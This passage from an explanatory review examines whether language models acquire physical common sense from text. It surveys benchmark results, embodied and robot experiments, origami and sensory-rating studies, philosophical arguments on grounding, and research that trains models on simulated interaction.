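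By late 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues had reached 90 percent on the original Winograd puzzles, up from 58 percent in the 2016 contest, with a language model trained on WinoGrande, their new set of puzzles. Models took longer to do well on the two larger tests. The table compares the best scores when each test came out in 2019 with those OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023 and those of three openly available models in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026). All figures are percentages.

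| Test | Guessing | People | Best system when the test came out | GPT-4, 2023 | Three open models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | about 95 | under 50 | 95.3 | 79 to 84 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 94 | 79 | 87.5 | 66 to 75 |

The last two columns don't mean that models have got worse, because the open models are not the strongest of 2026 and OpenAI showed GPT-4 some solved examples first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rescales such scores so that guessing counts as zero, which makes the two tests easier to compare. On that scale, the best of the three open models gets 78 percent on HellaSwag but only 49 percent on WinoGrande.

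GPT-4 matched people on one test and came fairly close on the other. If the tests measure what their makers intended, text contains far more commonsense knowledge than was assumed in the 2019 argument.

### Answering without the question

However, HellaSwag is a doubtful measure. Its right endings come from real texts, but a 2018 language model wrote the wrong ones, which often make no sense in any context. One example is advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the beginning of each description, leaving only the four endings, and about 68 percent of the models' choices stayed the same. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, fell from 92 percent correct to 70 percent, still far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

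They ran the same check on other tests with a smaller model, Gemma 3. These tests included PIQA, which asks how to achieve everyday physical goals, and the English part of Global PIQA, a newer multilingual version.

| Test | With the question (%) | Without it (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2 | 64.6 | 25 |
| PIQA | 86.4 | 77.1 | 50 |
| Global PIQA, English | 84.6 | 79.7 | 50 |
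| WinoGrande | 58.9 | 49.8 | 50 |

Only WinoGrande passed the check, because its answers are single words that don't reveal which one is correct. The remaining gap on WinoGrande is therefore more informative than the high scores on HellaSwag.

The PIQA result is harder to interpret. One question asks whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a trash bag or a tin can and then tying it with a rubber band. A model can reject the tin can without seeing the question, but it may do so because it has learned that tin cans can't be inflated or tied shut, which is commonsense physics. A correct answer without the question is therefore evidence that the test is badly designed, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

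Newer written tests are designed to catch what older ones missed. *BrainBench* (2026) sorts trick questions by the type of mistake they invite. Models averaged 73 percent on questions about naive physics, but only 40 percent on questions with an unstated physical constraint, such as that someone asking whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash needs the car there. The best model on the constraint questions, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73 percent. On *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues' set of physical and social reasoning questions about short stories, 147 people generally did better than four OpenAI models, all now old.

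The car wash question is the sort of case Storks and colleagues had in mind, because it leaves out the fact needed to answer it. But a written question was enough to expose the gap.

### Language models in the Animal-AI arena

Written tests describe a situation and usually mention whatever matters. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) instead had language models control an agent in Animal-AI, a simulated arena with working physics and tasks taken from experiments on animals. The agent is a ball that must collect green and yellow spheres, which stand in for food, before time runs out. Red spheres and red zones end the attempt.

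Animal-AI has 900 tasks in ten levels. Mecattaf and colleagues used four from each level, the same 40 that 59 children aged six to ten had played in an earlier study. They also had scores from the ten best entrants to a 2019 competition. These agents had trained in this environment with reinforcement learning but had never seen the test tasks.

The language models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which can take images as input. At each turn the model received a picture from the agent's position, its remaining health and everything that had happened so far in the attempt. It replied with commands. "Go" moved the agent a number of steps, "Turn" rotated it by a number of degrees, and "Think" let the model reason in words without moving. If the reward was behind the agent, for instance, a sensible reply was to note this using "Think" and then turn 180 degrees. Each model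 tried each task three times, with at most 30 replies per attempt.

| Level | What the tasks require | How the language models did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Going to a reward in a large arena | Solved some |
| 2 | Choosing the more valuable reward | Solved some |
| 3 | Getting around walls and over ramps | Low, similar to the trained agents |
| 4 | Avoiding harmful areas | Very low |
| 5 | Inferring where a hidden reward must be, or knocking one off a ledge with a block | Occasional successes |
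| 6 | Tasks like the earlier ones in different colours | Occasional successes |
| 7 | Tasks like the earlier ones with the lights going out | Close to zero |
| 8 | Finding rewards hidden behind obstacles | Occasional successes, similar to the trained agents |
| 9 | Telling larger from smaller numbers of rewards | Very low, similar to the trained agents |
| 10 | Using a tool to get a reward | Very low, similar to the trained agents |

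The language models never beat the trained agents, and the children did better than both overall. In levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, the models' scores overlapped with the middle half of the children's, so at least a quarter of the children did no better than the best language model on those levels. The children also struggled with the hardest levels.

In a second experiment, Mecattaf and colleagues gave the models a worked example with pictures, similar to the two-minute video about the game that the children had watched, and tested them again on the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude did slightly worse on level 1 and better on level 2. These changes may be noise, because each score is based on only 12 attempts and one more success raises it by about eight percentage points.

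Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that language models may lack physical common sense that children have. The experiment doesn't establish this very firmly, because the controls were clumsy. A model received no visual input while a command was running, so an agent turning 180 degrees could pass a reward without detecting it. Agents often aimed slightly off a sphere, missed it and had to come back. Children could adjust their course at every moment and learn from one task to the next, while the models started each task afresh.

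The models were also told in their instructions that they could see through transparent walls but not walk through them, that ramps lead over obstacles, and that heavy blocks need a longer push. This help complicates the result in the other direction, because much of it is the everyday physics that Animal-AI is meant to test. When an agent still failed to get past a transparent wall, the reason could not have been that it didn't know such walls block movement, since it had been given that fact.

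### Animal experiments and robots in 2026

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models, but several studies come close. Bugaud (2026) converted rodent experiments into text, with the surroundings drawn in keyboard characters. Open models scored well below rough reference values for real rodents, while the best proprietary models about matched them. One model's success rate ranged from 20 to 57 percent when only the interface settings changed. That difference is larger than many studies report between models, which suggests caution about the Animal-AI scores as well.

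*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, tested language models on a range of simulated robots and one real robot dog. In the part closest to Animal-AI, the models steered a simulated dog through eleven tasks, such as finding a red sphere behind obstacles, getting through a maze, and returning to the start after all the landmarks vanished. A separate program controlled the legs, so the models only had to choose directions and speeds. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40.

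When a goal was visible but invisible walls blocked the direct route, Opus 4.6 scored 15 percent and the newer Opus 4.7 only 3 percent. Models mostly had trouble keeping track of where the robot was. A compass that gave the direction in degrees helped every model, more than most extra pictures did. With a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, a pointer that showed which object was under it and how far away that object was raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 percent on a set of ten tasks. These aids supply measurements but no information about how plates and stoves behave, so the improvement suggests that many failures had little to do with missing common sense.

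One failure on the real robot looks more like the kind the diagnostic claim predicts. The robot had to walk to a table behind it, which was marked with a large blue X. It was facing a glass door, and the model in control, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw the table's reflection and charged at the door until somebody stopped the robot. People who have used mirrors know that something seen in glass may be behind them. Grok could presumably have explained reflections if asked, so it probably had this knowledge but failed to use it. Similarly, models that treat objects out of view as absent could still say that objects persist.

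Berman and colleagues also tested whether models learn from practice. In one task, the model got a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out every movement in advance. All the models improved after a few practice runs, and Mythos Preview needed only one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. The models had learned a particular sequence of moves, which is weak support for the acquisition claim. This result is consistent with *BuilderBench*, where language models seldom learned by experimenting.

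*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on eleven kinds of task, two of which use Lego bricks. In one, the model designs a structure from digital parts, and the structure has to work and hold together. In the other, the model assembles a specified structure using a simulated arm with a camera on its wrist. The model acts on the bricks through a harness, which is software that carries out its commands and reports back.

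| Model and harness | Working designs (%) | Correct assemblies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 80 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Pi | 80 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, Pi | 70 | 0 |

The models could often work out what would stay up, but they succeeded in assembling it much less often. Dai and colleagues report that models tend to miss misalignments of a few millimetres, which matter a lot in Lego. One model's assembly score also fell from 50 to 10 percent when it was run with a different harness. These figures are rough because each task had 10 to 30 attempts, but they agree with *DeepPHY* (2025), which found that older models were better at describing physical events than at predicting or controlling them.

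### Which fold comes next?

Paper folding can test prediction without a robot, so robot errors can't explain a failure. In *Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?*, Agarwal, Wu and colleagues (2026) show a vision-language model a partly folded sheet and four pictures, one of which is the sheet after the next fold. In some versions, the model also gets a written instruction that specifies the two endpoints of the fold line, whether the crease is a mountain or a valley, and which layers of paper to fold.

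The difficulty depends on where the three wrong pictures come from. They may show unrelated figures, or other stages of the same figure. In the hardest version, a program makes them by changing one detail of the instruction, such as a point on the fold line, and carrying out the changed fold. The table gives the percentage correct for three sizes of an open model, Qwen3-VL. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

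| Written instruction | Wrong pictures | Small (8B) | Medium (32B) | Large (235B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Unrelated figures | 95.7 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
| No | Same figure, other stages | about 38 | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| Yes | Unrelated figures | 49.3 | 49.3 | 61.0 |
| Yes | Same figure, other stages | 40.3 | 56.9 | 69.2 |
| Yes | Result of a changed instruction | 29.4 | 35.4 | 34.1 |

The first two rows use a different set of figures from the others, so only comparisons within each group are fair. In the first row, a model can answer by picking the picture that looks most like the sheet it is shown. When all the pictures look alike, the task requires knowledge of what a single fold can do, and the medium model's score falls from 96.2 to 43.4 percent. The score of GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any in the table, falls from 92.1 to about 38 percent.

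Agarwal and colleagues take the fourth row as a sign that the larger models can make some use of the instruction. This is doubtful, because the models had the instruction in the third row too. The last row is clearer evidence. A model that understood "fold along this line" should distinguish the result from a fold along a different line, but none of the three did much better than chance.

A person might also struggle with written coordinates, so the last row partly tests geometry. That difficulty does not explain the results in the second row. Still, these models learned from existing pictures and text, without folding any paper.

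### How much does a flower smell?

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares what models and people associate with about 4,400 words, whereas the experiments so far tested what models can do. Its human ratings come from two existing collections, one from 829 people and one from 3,500.

The first collection covers seven general features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. In the second, people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including the sense of their body's inner state, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. For "flower", for example, they rated how much they experience it by smelling and how much they experience it using the torso.

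Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same instructions as the human participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. For each feature, the researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The seven general features gave 28 comparisons across the four models.

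| Kind of feature | Comparisons where a model agreed as well as people did | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Actions of the body | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 produced every success in the lower two rows. The text-only models did not reach human agreement on any sense or body part, and PaLM's ratings of bodily actions were almost unrelated to people's. Xu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people less often describe the movements that go with a thing, which would be another case of reporting bias.

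To see what images contributed, they compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. The newer model in each pair improved more on features that people rated as more closely tied to vision. This relationship accounted for 70 percent of the variation in improvement between features for the OpenAI models and 26 percent for Google's. Ratings of touch improved too, which makes sense if a picture of a cactus shows roughly what it would feel like. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so images may not account for all of the improvement, but a general improvement would not obviously favour features related to vision.

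*Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026), a comment on the study, points to another remedy. Other researchers had trained a model further on 2,000 human ratings of the age at which people learn a word, and its estimates improved substantially. If the same worked for smell, a model would need more information about people's ratings rather than the ability to smell. However, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to list the properties of abstract concepts in their own words, and found a large gap between the models' answers and people's. Training on ratings might bring a model's ratings closer to people's without closing this gap.

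It is also unclear how much the ratings matter for common sense. A model that underestimates how much people use their hands with a cup might still predict that a cup without a bottom won't hold tea.

### What blind people know about colour

People born blind must have learned what they know about colours mostly from what others say and from reasoning. As Xu and colleagues note, earlier studies found that blind people's concepts of colour can resemble those of sighted people.

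Two studies from Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University show the limits of this resemblance. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to sort and order animals by appearance. The groups agreed substantially about size, shape and skin texture. They disagreed most about colour, the feature sighted people find easiest to put into words, so the blind participants had not simply memorized descriptions. They seem to have inferred an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat, for example that a bat has the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

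In *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Kim and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups reasoned alike about why things have their colours. They judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely than two cars to be the same colour, because a banana's colour is natural to its kind and a stop sign's colour serves a purpose.

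These results count against the view that understanding a visible property requires seeing it. They also suggest that language can convey how things work better than it conveys simple facts about how they look, though one might expect roughly the reverse from a learner that only hears descriptions.

They are weaker evidence that a language model could do the same. A blind person lacks one sense but can still touch an animal, feel the warmth of the sun and ask a friend what colour a shirt is, while a model that learns only from text has no senses at all.

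### The octopus and the bear

Philosophers and linguists have argued about whether that matters in principle. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known argument that it does. In its thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen anything on the islands taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself.

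It can keep up small talk. Then the speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help. The argument behind the story goes roughly like this:

1. The meaning of a sentence is its connection to what the speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
2. Text contains only the form of sentences, without these connections.
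3. No learner can work out the connections from form alone.
4. So a model that learns only from text doesn't learn meaning.

The story included a prediction about behaviour that has held up poorly. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got no useful advice, but current language models answer such questions sensibly. A defender can reply that the octopus had overheard only two people, while a model is trained on thousands of accounts of meeting bears. That reply saves the story but makes it less useful against language models, because the defender concedes that enough text can supply the advice. The models' good advice does not refute the story's argument about meaning, since it does not prove that they mean anything by "bear".

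*Experience Grounds Language*, which Bisk and colleagues, including Joyce Chai, published the same year, makes a broader claim. It ranks five sources of learning, starting with small collections of text and followed by the web, perception, acting in the world, and living among other people. Bisk and colleagues hold that each step adds something the earlier ones lack. A learner with only a radio can't connect words to sights, one with a television can't try things out, and one who acts alone misses what people use language for. This mostly predicts what models will fail to learn, so experiments can test it. The results on origami and robots fit it fairly well, but models trained on web text did better on the written tests than many expected.

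In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a "pure thinker" with no senses is possible, and that it could do mathematics, for instance. This contradicts an assumption that often accompanies the octopus argument, that thinking requires senses. If he is right, a language model's lack of eyes and ears isn't enough to show that it doesn't think. His argument leaves open whether any actual model thinks, and a being that could do only mathematics would know nothing about physical things such as bears.

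Mollo and Millière challenge the second and third premises in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They accept that a model's words need a connection to the world, but argue that the connection can be indirect. On their account, an internal state of a model is about something if it carries information about that thing and training shaped it to do so. The people who wrote the training text had seen bears, so what they wrote carries information about bears. After the first stage of training, developers usually train a model further on people's judgements of its answers, and those judgements depend partly on whether the answers are true. This further training can therefore favour internal states because they match the facts, not merely because they predict the next word.

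Mollo and Millière also think learning from text alone can sometimes have this effect in limited domains. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. A camera would give a model new inputs, but those inputs would still need to acquire the right function.

Whether this succeeds depends on its theory of meaning, which many philosophers reject. Bender and Koller would presumably object that a model still has no intention to communicate. Test scores could not settle that disagreement, because the two sides could agree on everything a model does.

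### Meaning and the tipped cup

The dispute about whether a language model's words have meaning is separate from whether the model knows what will happen when somebody tips a cup. A robot arm that learned by practice to pour water without spilling, and never encountered a word, would be good at predicting what a tipped cup does but would have no words. Conversely, if Mollo and Millière are right, a language model's word "cup" may refer to cups even if the model can't judge when a particular cup will spill.

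For a household robot, knowing how a cup spills matters more than which theory of meaning is true. The same holds for the 2019 argument, which was about missing knowledge, because a program can have or lack knowledge of spilling under any theory of meaning.

Text conveys the general rule that a full cup spills when it tips, so the second step of the 2019 argument, that text lacks much commonsense knowledge, was too strong. Text is less help with how far a particular cup can tip before it spills. That depends on the cup's shape and how full it is, and nobody writes it down, partly because people judge it by eye as they pour. A model would have to see the water level and predict how the water will move, and the Lego and origami results suggest that models are still poor at this kind of judgement. Cameras and measuring tools could supply some of what is missing. Practice might supply more, but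 a model's failure without practice doesn't show that practice would help, so researchers have to compare it with a model that has practised.

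## Experiments that carry knowledge from simulated interaction into language

A few research groups have tested the acquisition claim directly by training a program on simulated interaction and then measuring how well it handled language.

### Learning "pillar" in one task and using it in another

Chaplot, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning*, trained a single agent in rooms built with the video game Doom to follow instructions such as "Go to the green torch" and answer questions such as "What color is the pillar?" Each room contained five objects, such as torches, pillars and keycards, in various colours and sizes.

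The researchers kept "red" and "pillar" out of the training instructions and "blue" and "torch" out of the training questions, but the agent encountered each word in the other task. To follow "Go to the red pillar" reliably in the test, it had to use what it had learned about both words from answering questions.

Earlier designs tended to tie a word to the task in which they had learned it. To avoid this, Chaplot and colleagues designed a "dual-attention unit". The network that processes the picture produces one map for each word in the vocabulary, which shows where in the picture that word applies. For "What color is the pillar?", the unit works like this:

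1. It multiplies the map of every word in the question by 1 and all other maps by 0, so the "pillar" map survives.
2. It adds up the surviving maps to get one map of the places that matter.
3. It returns to the full set of maps but looks only at those places. If the pillar is tall and red, the maps for "pillar", "tall" and "red" are all active there.
4. It uses the whole sentence to work out that the question is about colour, and keeps only the colour maps. The strongest is "red", so that is the answer.

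To follow an instruction, the agent uses only steps 1 and 2, then walks to the place they pick out. Both tasks use the same "pillar" map, so the agent can apply what it learned in one task to the other.

The table shows the percentage of test instructions and questions the agents got right. In the easy room, every object is in view from the start. In the hard room, the agent may have to look around.

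| Agent | Instructions, easy | Questions, easy | Instructions, hard | Questions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual attention, trained on both tasks | 86 | 53 | 86 | 38 |
| Dual attention, trained on one task | 63 | 31 | not reported | not reported |
| Best of six other designs | 33 | 33 | 29 | 33 |

The second row is the most useful comparison because it shows that training on the other task added 23 points for instructions and 22 for questions. The agent trained only on instructions still got 63 percent, presumably because many test instructions also contain a familiar word, as in "red torch". The 38 percent for questions in the hard room is less impressive, since a system that never looked at the room got 33.

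Transfer was also weaker in a house from House3D, the simulator used for EmbodiedQA. The agent followed 99 percent of its training instructions there but only 47 percent of the test instructions. The next-best design followed 37 percent of the test instructions.

So a word learned in one kind of practice can carry over to another. But the agent had learned only what pillars and blue things look like, and it didn't need practice for that. In another experiment, Chaplot and colleagues took an agent that had never encountered "red" or "pillar" and added two programs that could detect red things and pillars in a picture. The agent then followed at least 95 percent of each type of instruction containing these words in the easy room, and 68 to 93 percent in the hard room, depending on the type.

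### PIGLeT and the emptied mug

In *PIGLeT*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) tried to teach a model something closer to common sense, namely what actions do to objects. For example, a thrown glass cup breaks, but a plastic one doesn't. They had a program carry out household tasks in AI2-THOR and recorded 280,000 interactions in which something changed. Each record describes up to two objects before and after the action, using 42 attributes such as size, temperature and whether the object is broken.

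PIGLeT combines a physics network with a language model. The physics network is a small neural network that learns from these records to predict an object's attributes after an action. The language model was trained on Wikipedia and books. To connect them, Zellers and colleagues used 500 further interactions that crowd workers had described in English. From these, the language model learned to translate a sentence about an action into the numerical code that the physics network uses for that action, and to describe the result.

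In one example, a robot empties a mug of water near a sink. PIGLeT handles it as follows:

1. It receives the attributes of the mug and the sink, and a sentence saying that the robot empties the mug.
2. The language model turns the sentence into the code for emptying the mug.
3. The physics network applies this code to both objects and predicts that the mug no longer contains water and that the sink stays as it was.
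4. The language model can then write a sentence saying that the mug is now empty.

T5, a Google language model trained on the same 500 English examples but not on the interaction records, predicted that the sink would lose all its water too.

The table gives the percentage of objects for which each system predicted every attribute correctly. The last column shows the results for the 30 kinds of object, including mugs, that Zellers and colleagues left out of the 500 English examples.

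| System | All objects | Objects in the English examples | Objects left out of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGLeT | 81.1 | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| T5, about 100 times larger | 64.2 | 79.5 | 59.1 |
| GPT-3, given examples in its prompt | 22.4 | 22.4 | 21.4 |
| Predicting that nothing changes | 25.5 | 29.9 | 24.0 |

The best evidence for the acquisition claim comes from comparing PIGLeT with and without the 280,000 interactions, which is nearly the test the claim requires. Accuracy on a separate set of examples was 10.4 percent without the interactions and 81.8 percent with them.

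Part of this gain, however, comes from familiarity with the simulator's format. Without the records, PIGLeT had only 500 examples to learn how to fill in 42 attributes. Familiarity with the format also affects the comparison with T5. PIGLeT was right about whether an object was broken 99.0 percent of the time and T5 98.1 percent, but the gap was much wider for size, at 92.3 and 83.9 percent. The simulator sorts sizes into eight categories whose boundaries can't be worked out from common sense.

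To test PIGLeT on words missing from its training text, Zellers and colleagues also trained a version after removing every sentence about the 30 objects from Wikipedia and the books. This cut more than 20,000 occurrences of "mug" alone. The new version still correctly predicted what would happen to mugs about 80 percent of the time. The ordinary version did roughly seven points better on the 30 objects, so training on text about them helped too.

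PIGLeT could do this because the interaction records did include mugs. It was also given only two objects at a time, so it could often identify by elimination which one an unfamiliar word referred to. Elimination would be much harder in a real kitchen with dozens of objects in view.

PIGLeT was less good at putting its predictions into words. When people rated sentences from −1 to 1 for how faithfully they described what had happened, PIGLeT scored 0.22, a T5 model of similar size 0.15, and human writers 0.71. When a mug was filled with coffee, for instance, PIGLeT predicted the change correctly but left the coffee out of its sentence.

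Zellers and colleagues motivate their approach partly with a 1963 experiment in which kittens failed to learn from passive experience. But PIGLeT's own training was closer to passive than active, because it learned from records of actions that were all chosen by another program.

### Turning simulated housework into training text

In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) got experience into a language model in a simpler way, by writing it down. They used two methods to collect the experience in VirtualHome, a simulated household.

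One was planning, in which a search program tried sequences of actions in the simulator to reach a goal. For "set up table", the goal might be that a fork and a plate are on the table. The program earned 2 points when it achieved part of the goal and lost 0.1 points for every step. It saved the successful sequence.

The other was random exploration, in which several simulated people wandered around and picked things up or put them down while the program recorded where every object went.

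Xiang and colleagues turned these records into four kinds of exercise. The model had to write a plan for a chore, name the chore a plan describes, count the objects in a place, or trace an object's path. In one tracing exercise, Tom picks up a plate in the kitchen and puts it on a table in the living room, and Mary then takes it to the bedroom. The model should answer "kitchen, living room, bedroom".

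Training a model on such narrow exercises can make it forget other things, because it changes numerical settings that the model needs for ordinary language. The researchers limited this in two ways. They froze the original settings and trained only a small correction to them, and they also penalized changes to important settings. The model minimizes

*L* + λ × Σ *Fᵢhᵢ*²,

where *L* is its error on the exercises, *hᵢ* is the change to setting *i*, and *Fᵢ* measures how much that setting matters for predicting ordinary text. λ controls the strength of the penalty. If one setting has an *F* of 10 and another has an *F* of 0.1, the same change costs 100 times as much in the first. The model therefore learns mostly by changing settings that matter little for other text.

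The table shows results for two open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and LLaMA (13 billion), and for the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which had none of this training. Plan and path scores measure overlap with a reference answer, and the other scores are percentages correct.

| Test | In the exercises? | GPT-J before | GPT-J after | LLaMA before | LLaMA after | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
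| Plans for familiar chores | Yes | 34.3 | 51.2 | 41.8 | 52.1 | 40.6 |
| Plans for new chores | Yes | 34.2 | 49.6 | 38.8 | 47.4 | 41.0 |
| Naming a chore from its plan | Yes | 88.0 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 95.1 |
| Counting objects | Yes | 30.4 | 67.0 | 29.4 | 79.4 | 66.5 |
| Tracing an object's path | Yes | 33.9 | 98.7 | 38.8 | 97.0 | 59.5 |
| Picking an object related to a chore | No | 77.8 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 86.6 | 83.9 |
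| Picking an unrelated object | No | 35.2 | 39.5 | 43.2 | 30.3 | 87.7 |
| Naming a chore from its end state | No | 69.1 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 68.3 | 83.6 |
| Where an object was before or after | No | 30.0 | 34.5 | 28.5 | 79.0 | 67.5 |

The models improved a lot on most of the tasks they had practised, including planning chores that weren't in the training data. People judged that GPT-J's plans would get the chore done 62.4 percent of the time, up from 24.0 percent.

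Results on the other four tests were mixed. LLaMA improved most at saying where an object was before or after some point, but those questions use the same kind of story as the path exercises. It got worse at two of the others. Xiang and colleagues included the question about unrelated objects because a model can often find the related object from which words tend to occur together. LLaMA's score on the unrelated objects fell to 30.3 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices. LLaMA seems to have learned little from practice about what a chore requires.

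The training did little harm to the models' general language ability. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 3.44 to 3.54 for GPT-J and from 3.04 to 3.07 for LLaMA. Without the protection against forgetting, GPT-J's score for picking related objects fell from 77.8 to 51.3. But the acquisition claim requires better language understanding, and the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

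### Newer models and tests outside the simulator

In *Growing Through Experience*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated Xiang and colleagues' tests with much larger models. Training the largest would have been expensive, so they trained a smaller model on simulated experience and applied the resulting change in its next-word probabilities to the larger one. If training makes the smaller model twice as likely to choose "open" as the next word, the method also doubles the larger model's probability for "open", then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

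Their largest model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, averaged 74.3 across all the tests, compared with 70.9 for GPT-4o without such training. The comparison doesn't include the 405-billion-parameter model before training, so it doesn't show how much the experience helped. Zhang and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter version improved from 67.5 to 73.3, but the individual scores they list for the trained model average only about 65.3. Its score for picking unrelated objects fell from 76.5 to 38.3. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the most convincing gain, from 57.5 to 70.8 after ordinary training on the simulated experience.

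All these tests are about simulated housework. Bredis, Dereka and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds*, looked for gains on other kinds of tasks. They trained Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning in one lightweight simulator at a time. The model received a picture and an instruction, wrote out its reasoning and chose an action, such as turning left by 15 degrees. Unlike PIGLeT, it learned from the results of its own actions.

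Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, trained language models that read only text. Their program assembles random scenes from parts such as blocks, pulleys and springs, simulates them, and writes questions about the results, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. The model earns a reward if its answer is within 5 percent of the simulator's. The program discards any question whose answer stays the same when it removes an object or glues parts together, since a model could answer such a question correctly while misunderstanding the scene.

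The table shows some of the results from outside the training simulators, as percentages. Bredis and colleagues' model had practised household tasks, and Prabhudesai and colleagues' model was Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | Playing unfamiliar video games | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Household tasks | Planning a route from video | 30.9 | 32.5 |
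| Household tasks | Reasoning about situations robots face | 38.3 | 39.0 |
| Household tasks | General questions about images | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| Simulated mechanics | International Physics Olympiad, mechanics | 19.8 | 25.2 |
| Simulated mechanics | Indian engineering entrance exam | 34.4 | 52.3 |
| Simulated mechanics | Competition mathematics | 78.4 | 82.8 |

Bredis and colleagues report a 50 percent relative improvement on games, but the model still scored only 6 percent. Most of the other gains are a point or two and come from single training runs, so some may be due to chance. The model clearly kept its general ability with images, but there is little sign that practising household tasks taught it much about the real world.

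The physics gains are larger and more consistent. However, the olympiad set has only 77 questions, so a gain of 5.4 points is about four more correct answers. Training on ordinary mathematics problems helped about as much. Two other teams' versions of the same Qwen2.5 model, trained on such problems, scored 24.7 and 25.5 percent on the olympiad questions. For a smaller model, simulated physics worked better than mathematics problems, raising the score from 5.7 to 13.2 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for mathematics. A good part of the improvement therefore seems to come from practice in reasoning, not from new knowledge of how blocks and pulleys move.

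Practice in video games may have a similar effect. *Game-RL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on questions about games improved four vision-language models on general tests of visual reasoning. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) found that training for robot tasks left most scores on general vision tests roughly unchanged and raised two.

A model can also get better at physical common sense without any practice. *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a physical common sense test rose from 47.4 to 54.3 percent, and attributes the gain to carefully chosen training examples.

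### Learning the rules that programmers wrote

PIGLeT is also open to the objection that programmers wrote the physics of its simulated kitchen, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that its knowledge is confined to THOR. THOR's designers gave objects only three possible temperatures (hot, cold and room temperature), so PIGLeT could never learn that tea can be lukewarm.

PIGLeT tests the connection between physical knowledge and language, and for that purpose it doesn't seem to matter where the physics came from. If the method works with records from a simulated kitchen, it should work with records from a real one. But someone would have to collect hundreds of thousands of such records from a real kitchen, where no program keeps a list of every object's attributes.

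The objection is also weaker for simulators that apply general laws of motion, such as the one Prabhudesai and colleagues used. After training, their model solved a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star in four of eight attempts, up from none. The simulator has no ready-made parts for that situation, so the model wasn't just repeating scenes it had practised. It may have learned to set up equations better, which would also explain its improvement in mathematics.

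Knowledge from one simulator carries over only partly to others. *DynaPix* (2026) trained a vision-language model on one set of simulated videos to pick the picture that shows a scene's exact future. The model's accuracy rose from 42.1 to 86.7 percent on that kind of video, but only from 39.3 to 48.1 percent and from 17.5 to 48.4 percent on videos from two other simulators. On one of these two simulators, it became much better at questions tied to an event but hardly improved at judging how the scene would look after a given time. Knowledge of the order of events may carry over better than knowledge of their timing.

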